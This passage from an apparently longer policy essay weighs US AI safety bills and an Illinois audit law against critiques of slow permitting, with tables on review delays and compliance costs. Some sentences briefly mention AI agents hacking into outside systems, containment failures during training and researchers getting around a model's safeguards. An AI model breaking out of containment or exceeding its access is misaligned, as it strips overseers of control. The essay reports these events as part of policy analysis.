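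A writer who supports these changes can also ask for an AI licence with a deadline and a stated level of danger below which the model may be sold. That writer can't consistently support Hassett's demand that models be "proven safe", because that demand would give AI developers the kind of open-ended duty that reformers want to remove from nuclear power.

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* comes close to this position without sharing the fear of catastrophe. It rejects a ban and says "doomers" misrepresent the technology, but it calls for independent experts to "monitor, test, and approve" at least the more powerful systems. It says railways, aviation and nuclear energy also needed a regulatory framework, and that the most successful approaches combined clear government standards with procedures that kept costs low. It makes no exception for AI, because it applies the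 same formula to AI models as to reactors.

### Two other replies

Supporters can also answer that they have always judged rules by their results. They oppose a review that delays railways without improving them, but support one that prevents a disaster without imposing an unreasonable burden. This answers the charge of inconsistency, because they hold no principle against regulation that supporting an AI rule would violate.

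Appealing to results doesn't show that any particular AI rule is good. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and a law that prevented a catastrophe would leave no visible evidence. Defenders of NEPA can also appeal to results by citing the highways it stopped. Supporters of AI rules should say in advance what would count as failure, so that they don't use "results" to excuse whatever rule they like. For example, a review could count as a failure if it delayed every release by two months and in three years never led a developer to change a model.

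A weaker reply is that frontier rules cover only a few very large companies. Few companies build reactors either, and abundance writers do not think this excuses slow licensing. A rule that covers few companies can also affect many people. Delaying a model may affect hundreds of millions of users, far more than the few hundred future residents affected by delaying a block of flats.

The reply is partly right. A revenue threshold protects small competitors, and one agency can build up experience with a handful of developers, whereas thousands of local boards each judge housing projects in their own way. These are good reasons to expect a rule for frontier AI to work better than planning review, once supporters have shown a danger worth regulating.

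### Data centres

Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An Argument with The Argument*, offers a better test of consistency than looking at who funds the movement. Residents are fighting data centres with public meetings, air-quality standards and lawsuits, tools that abundance writers criticise when people use them against housing. Gyauch-Lewis asks those writers to explain how the two cases differ.

Jerusalem Demsas had already replied that developers have little trouble building data centres, so they don't need a movement to help them, and that the main abundance groups' bills have nothing to do with data centres. Gyauch-Lewis answers that opponents have blocked or delayed projects worth tens of billions of dollars. She also cites the Foundation for American Innovation's infrastructure director, who argued in testimony to Congress against subjecting data centres to environmental review.

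Other figures count against Demsas's first point. Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* says that local opposition helped block or stall 48 projects in 2025. The New Republic's *Bombs and Porn Are Bad Reasons to Build More Data Centers* cites a Bloomberg report that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of data-centre capacity planned for the year had been delayed or cancelled, though not necessarily because of local opposition.

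A consistent abundance writer can reply that the two cases often don't differ. Stopping a data centre doesn't make any model safer, and the company can build elsewhere. Schneier on Security's *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (2026) suggests that protesting against a data centre may feel like the only practical way to object to AI. It also suggests that AI companies may be counting on this, since they can overcome the protests that matter to them. People who want safer models would do better to seek a rule about models.

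The New Republic reports that xAI began operating a data centre in Memphis without going through permitting, and that its fumes reached a community with badly polluted air. An abundance supporter can oppose open-ended hearings and still think xAI should have obtained an air permit, because the permit's limits are written down and the company can read them beforehand. But the company must still get the permit in advance, so anyone who defends this requirement accepts that some activities should wait for approval.

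### Whether safety advocates must accept review of housing and energy

Supporters of AI review can apply the same test in reverse, by replacing "AI model" with "block of flats" in their argument and asking whether they still believe it. If they want review because a model could cause an irreversible catastrophe, their argument gives them no reason to accept hearings on new flats. If they say that companies must prove their products safe, or that everyone affected should have a say, their argument also applies to flats, because no builder can prove that a new building will do no harm, and it affects its neighbours without their consent.

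Some supporters of AI safety rules already support building more. Mowshowitz campaigns against a law that restricts shipping. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, joined a letter in November 2024 asking Congress to pass energy permitting reform. AI Now Institute cites the letter as an example of lobbying by technology interests, but supporting permitting reform is compatible with supporting AI safeguards.

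Advocates who think AI is advancing too fast have a reason to oppose new power supplies, since data centres need electricity. But slow permits also delay electricity for homes and factories, and they may not slow AI much, because data centres can generate their own power on site. The New Republic reports that natural gas provides more than three-quarters of the on-site power that data centres are now bringing into use. A shortage of grid connections may therefore make the air in a neighbourhood dirtier without preventing the developer from training the same model.

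## Three AI proposals judged by the same questions

American legislators have proposed AI rules ranging from a yearly audit to a permanent ban. Of the three proposals compared here, the mildest is SB 315, which Illinois passed. The other two are federal bills, one from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal and one from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The vetocracy critique has little force against the Illinois law. It applies to the Hawley–Blumenthal bill mainly because of what the bill omits. It applies strongly to the Sanders–Casar bill, though more to its pause than to its ban.

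Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind, after California's and New York's, and the first to require an independent audit every year. Its most demanding requirements apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), these developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and report on each new or substantially modified model before deploying it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the plan and audit requirements start a year later.

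The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Nobody could release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations without joining the programme and giving the department any code, training data or model weights it requested. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, a thousand times New York's penalty for operating without a disclosure statement.

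Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need the department's authorisation to develop advanced models and its approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) gives the bill's threshold as 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in the other two proposals.

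| Question | Illinois SB 315 | Hawley–Blumenthal | Sanders–Casar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Introduced September 2025, not passed | Introduced September 2026, not passed |
| Who can stop a model? | Nobody through the audit | The Energy Department, if it treats the developer as uncooperative | Congress through the ban and pause, then the new department |
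| Whom does the procedure bind? | Developers | Developers, and the department if it wants a new size threshold | Developers, and the department, which must write rules before the pause ends |
| What happens if officials are slow? | Releases continue | Unclear, because the bill has no deadline | Models stay off the market |
| Who may sue? | Probably only the state over safety duties, as in California and New York | The bill gives private parties no right to sue | Opponents of an approval, unless the act prevents it |
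| How many purposes? | One | Several, including "healthy labor markets" | Mainly one |
| Is the harm irreversible? | Yes, in the worst cases | Some of the listed harms are | Yes |
| Who carries it out? | Private auditors | The Energy Department, with no new money | A department that does not exist yet |

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois auditor checks a developer's compliance once a year, and no release depends on the result. A critical report may embarrass the developer or lead the state to seek a penalty, but the model stays on sale.

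Supporters of stricter rules have more reason to complain. According to Akerman, a law firm that called the bill "intentionally modest", the auditor checks whether a developer follows its own safety policies. A developer with a weak policy could therefore pass every audit. The developer also hires the auditor, the arrangement that led to false reports in Gujarat.

Fukuyama's complaint about accumulation applies better to the three state laws together than to SB 315 alone. Levi and colleagues see an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three states have in effect set one national standard. The evidence so far fits the single-standard view better, because Illinois copied most of its duties from the other two states and only Illinois requires the audit. If another state required a different audit, the patchwork view would become more convincing.

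The House passed the bill 110–0 and the Senate passed it 52–5, according to the software company Airia (2026). A rule is easier to pass when it gives nobody the power to stop a model, but without that power it may also fail to prevent a disaster.

### The missing deadline in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill bars a developer from releasing a model unless the developer "participates" in the testing programme, but it doesn't specify when participation is complete. If joining and handing over the requested materials is enough, the developer could release the model even after an alarming test, because the bill sets no pass mark. If participation includes waiting for the tests to finish, the bill would impose an approval requirement with no deadline, and officials could prolong the wait by asking for more material.

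According to Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), the bill gives the department no formal power to regulate, but the duty to hand over information is a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to grow. The bill provides for some growth by requiring the department to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress within 360 days, including licensing requirements. The department would also have to develop options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalisation. But Congress would have to approve any such system, whereas much of NEPA's power to delay came from court rulings.

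Under the bill, testers would also look for a wide range of "adverse AI incidents". These include loss of control and threats to infrastructure, as well as a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. The long list does little harm while the tests have no pass mark. If Congress later added a pass mark without shortening the list, officials could hold back a model because it might put people out of work, even if it posed no danger to anyone's life.

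The bill could also cover small companies, since it applies to anyone who "owns, or substantially modifies" a model above the threshold, regardless of revenue. A start-up that adapted a very large downloadable model for hospitals might have to join the programme. The Energy Secretary could propose a better definition, but it would take effect only if a resolution approving it passed Congress and became law. This procedure constrains the regulator and would make an outdated threshold hard to raise or lower.

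The bill's expiry clause also has a flaw. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the clause does not mention the ban on releasing models outside the programme. Read literally, the clause would leave the ban in force after the programme ended, when no developer could comply with it. A court would probably avoid that result, but adding a sentence to the bill would remove the doubt.

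The bill covers publishing a model's weights, the release that is hardest to undo, because its definition of deployment includes it. The bill does not restrict a developer's internal use of a model, so it would not have prohibited the tests and training runs behind the containment failures of 2026. But the duty to cooperate applies once a developer takes steps to begin training, so the department could examine a model long before its release.

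### A pause that lasts until a department is ready

The ban on superintelligence is the strictest part of the Sanders–Casar bill, but it adds few veto points because Congress itself would make the decision. Its main weakness is how it defines superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, which might include models already on sale. The press release in the Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers more narrowly to AI that exceeds people across most domains. Someone would still have to decide when a system had crossed that threshold. Since some violations could bring 20 years in prison, developers would probably stay well below it.

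The pause would create more veto points than the ban. According to The Standard, it would last until the new department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. The Senate could prolong it by refusing to confirm the department's leaders, and Congress could prolong it by withholding money. A president who opposed the department could leave posts empty, and a lawsuit against the rules might add years. Any of these actions could keep the whole industry stopped without a vote to extend the pause.

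The approvals that followed could attract lawsuits like those over bridges and railways, and NEPA may require an environmental study first. If a model needed several new power stations, opponents of its licence would have a plausible reason to ask for a study. Congress could bar such suits, but only by saying so in the act.

The pause might also interfere with safety work, because nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered model while it lasted. If someone found a way around a model's safeguards, as researchers did with Fable 5, the developer might be able to add an outside filter but could not retrain the model to refuse. The dangers of models already in use would continue, and much of the research that could make later models safer would be illegal.

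Supporters can reply that they want to prevent the loss of human control over AI, which may be impossible to remedy later. On that question, their bill does better than the other two. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports Casar's explanation that the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, which happens inside companies, beyond the reach of a rule on releases. The size of the danger supports having some way to stop such work, but it doesn't justify tying the end of the pause to a department's hiring.

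### Veto points in Congress

Congress's own veto points have helped keep both federal bills from becoming law. In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote, citing the AI agents that had hacked into outside systems. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that House speaker Mike Johnson signalled there would be no action on AI before the November election. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

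Democrats will control both chambers from January. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. President Trump opposes such regulation, and overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Even if every Democrat supported it, the Sanders–Casar bill would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

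Other bills may overtake all three proposals. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws and let federal officials block unsafe models. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley plans a different approach, a bill that would make companies liable for harm from AI agents they design recklessly.

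The FRONTIER Act could end the Illinois audits before they start. As introduced in July, it would replace the Illinois, New York and California safety laws with federal rules, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. It would require its own independent reviews. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two main authors, has since been rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. The act began as part of a 269-page draft that might have gone to eight House committees, so its authors split the draft into 11 bills. The same obstacles that Fukuyama described to passing a budget are delaying regulation here.

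### Review time and the pace of releases

A review that seems short for a bridge can be long for an AI model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the leading model stays in the lead for a median of 49 days. A 30-day review that starts when a model is ready for release would take up about three-fifths of that time. In 90 days, the lead would typically change almost twice, and in 300 days about six times.

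A developer could lose its lead before selling anything if it alone had to wait for review. If all the leading developers faced the same review, they would keep their relative positions, but their customers would always be using older models than they would without it.

The delay is much shorter if testers start during training. In the last column of the table, they start 60 days before the model is ready. They also need 14 days with the finished version, because late changes can give a model new abilities. The figures in brackets show the delay as a multiple of 49 days.

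| Length of review | Delay if it starts when the model is ready | Delay if it starts 60 days earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days (0.6) | 14 days (0.3) |
| 90 days | 90 days (1.8) | 30 days (0.6) |
| 300 days | 300 days (6.1) | 240 days (4.9) |

A 90-day review that starts early delays customers no more than a 30-day review that starts late. The 300-day review would still cause a long delay, because starting it early enough to avoid one would mean doing most of it before there was a nearly finished model to test.

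Under the earlier break-even rule, assuming $60 billion a year in lost benefits and a $10 trillion catastrophe, a 90-day delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by at least about 0.15 percentage points. If the early start cuts the delay to 30 days, a reduction of about 0.05 points is enough.

Early testing would mean that more people handle a model's weights before release, which gives thieves more opportunities to steal them. Testers could reduce this risk by working on the developer's computers instead of taking copies.

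Long reviews also need more staff. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. That is roughly 57 new models a year between those dates. If each review took 90 days, the Energy Department would have about 14 models under review at any time, and at 300 days it would have about 47. Without new money, the department would probably fall behind even if it intended to work quickly.

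### What compliance costs

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimates that safety rules would add about 1–2% to the cost of AI. Rohit Krishnan, who writes about technology and economics, disputes this and thinks rules affect an industry more than the direct expense of following them suggests.

They may both be right, but about different rules. For a model that costs $1 billion, 1–2% is $10–20 million, which would pay for many testers and auditors. But if delay costs customers $60 billion a year, a delay of about three hours costs them $20 million. Alexander's estimate is therefore plausible for SB 315, which makes nobody wait, but it would badly understate the cost of a 90-day review that began when the model was ready.

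Stating compliance costs as a percentage of the cost of AI also hides how much the burden varies between companies. A $15 million compliance bill is 3% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year, but 0.03% for one that earns $50 billion. Better evidence should be available in 2028, when developers start paying for the Illinois audits, though it won't include projects that developers abandoned to avoid the expense.

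### Changes that would answer the objections

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill most needs a deadline. Congress could give the department 60 days from receiving a developer's files to finish testing. Testers might then miss dangers that take longer to find, and a developer could use up the testers' time by handing over disorganised files. Starting the 60 days only when the files are complete would discourage this, but officials could then delay a model by repeatedly calling the files incomplete. The bill could allow officials to do that only once.

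A deadline also needs a consequence. If the department misses it, the law could let the developer release the model, as the American AI Security Act would. Understaffing would then lead to false approvals instead of blocked releases. Congress could limit that risk by letting developers offer the model only from their own computers once the deadline passes, where they can switch it off, and publish the weights only after the review is finished. This rule would burden developers of open models most, and some of them are small.

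The Sanders–Casar pause should have an expiry date, such as twelve months after enactment, and any extension should require a vote. This would stop opponents of the new department from prolonging the pause by leaving posts empty. But AI companies could wait for the pause to end, and Congress might fail to extend it even if the danger had grown. The pause should also exempt repairs to models already in use and research on making models safer. Some developers would abuse the exemption, since the same training methods can make a model both safer and more capable.

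A revenue threshold like the one in Illinois would exempt small companies that adapt large models, but also a start-up that had raised billions of dollars and not yet sold anything. Adding a threshold for spending on computing power would cover that start-up, but Newsom's objection about small, specialised models applies to any size threshold.
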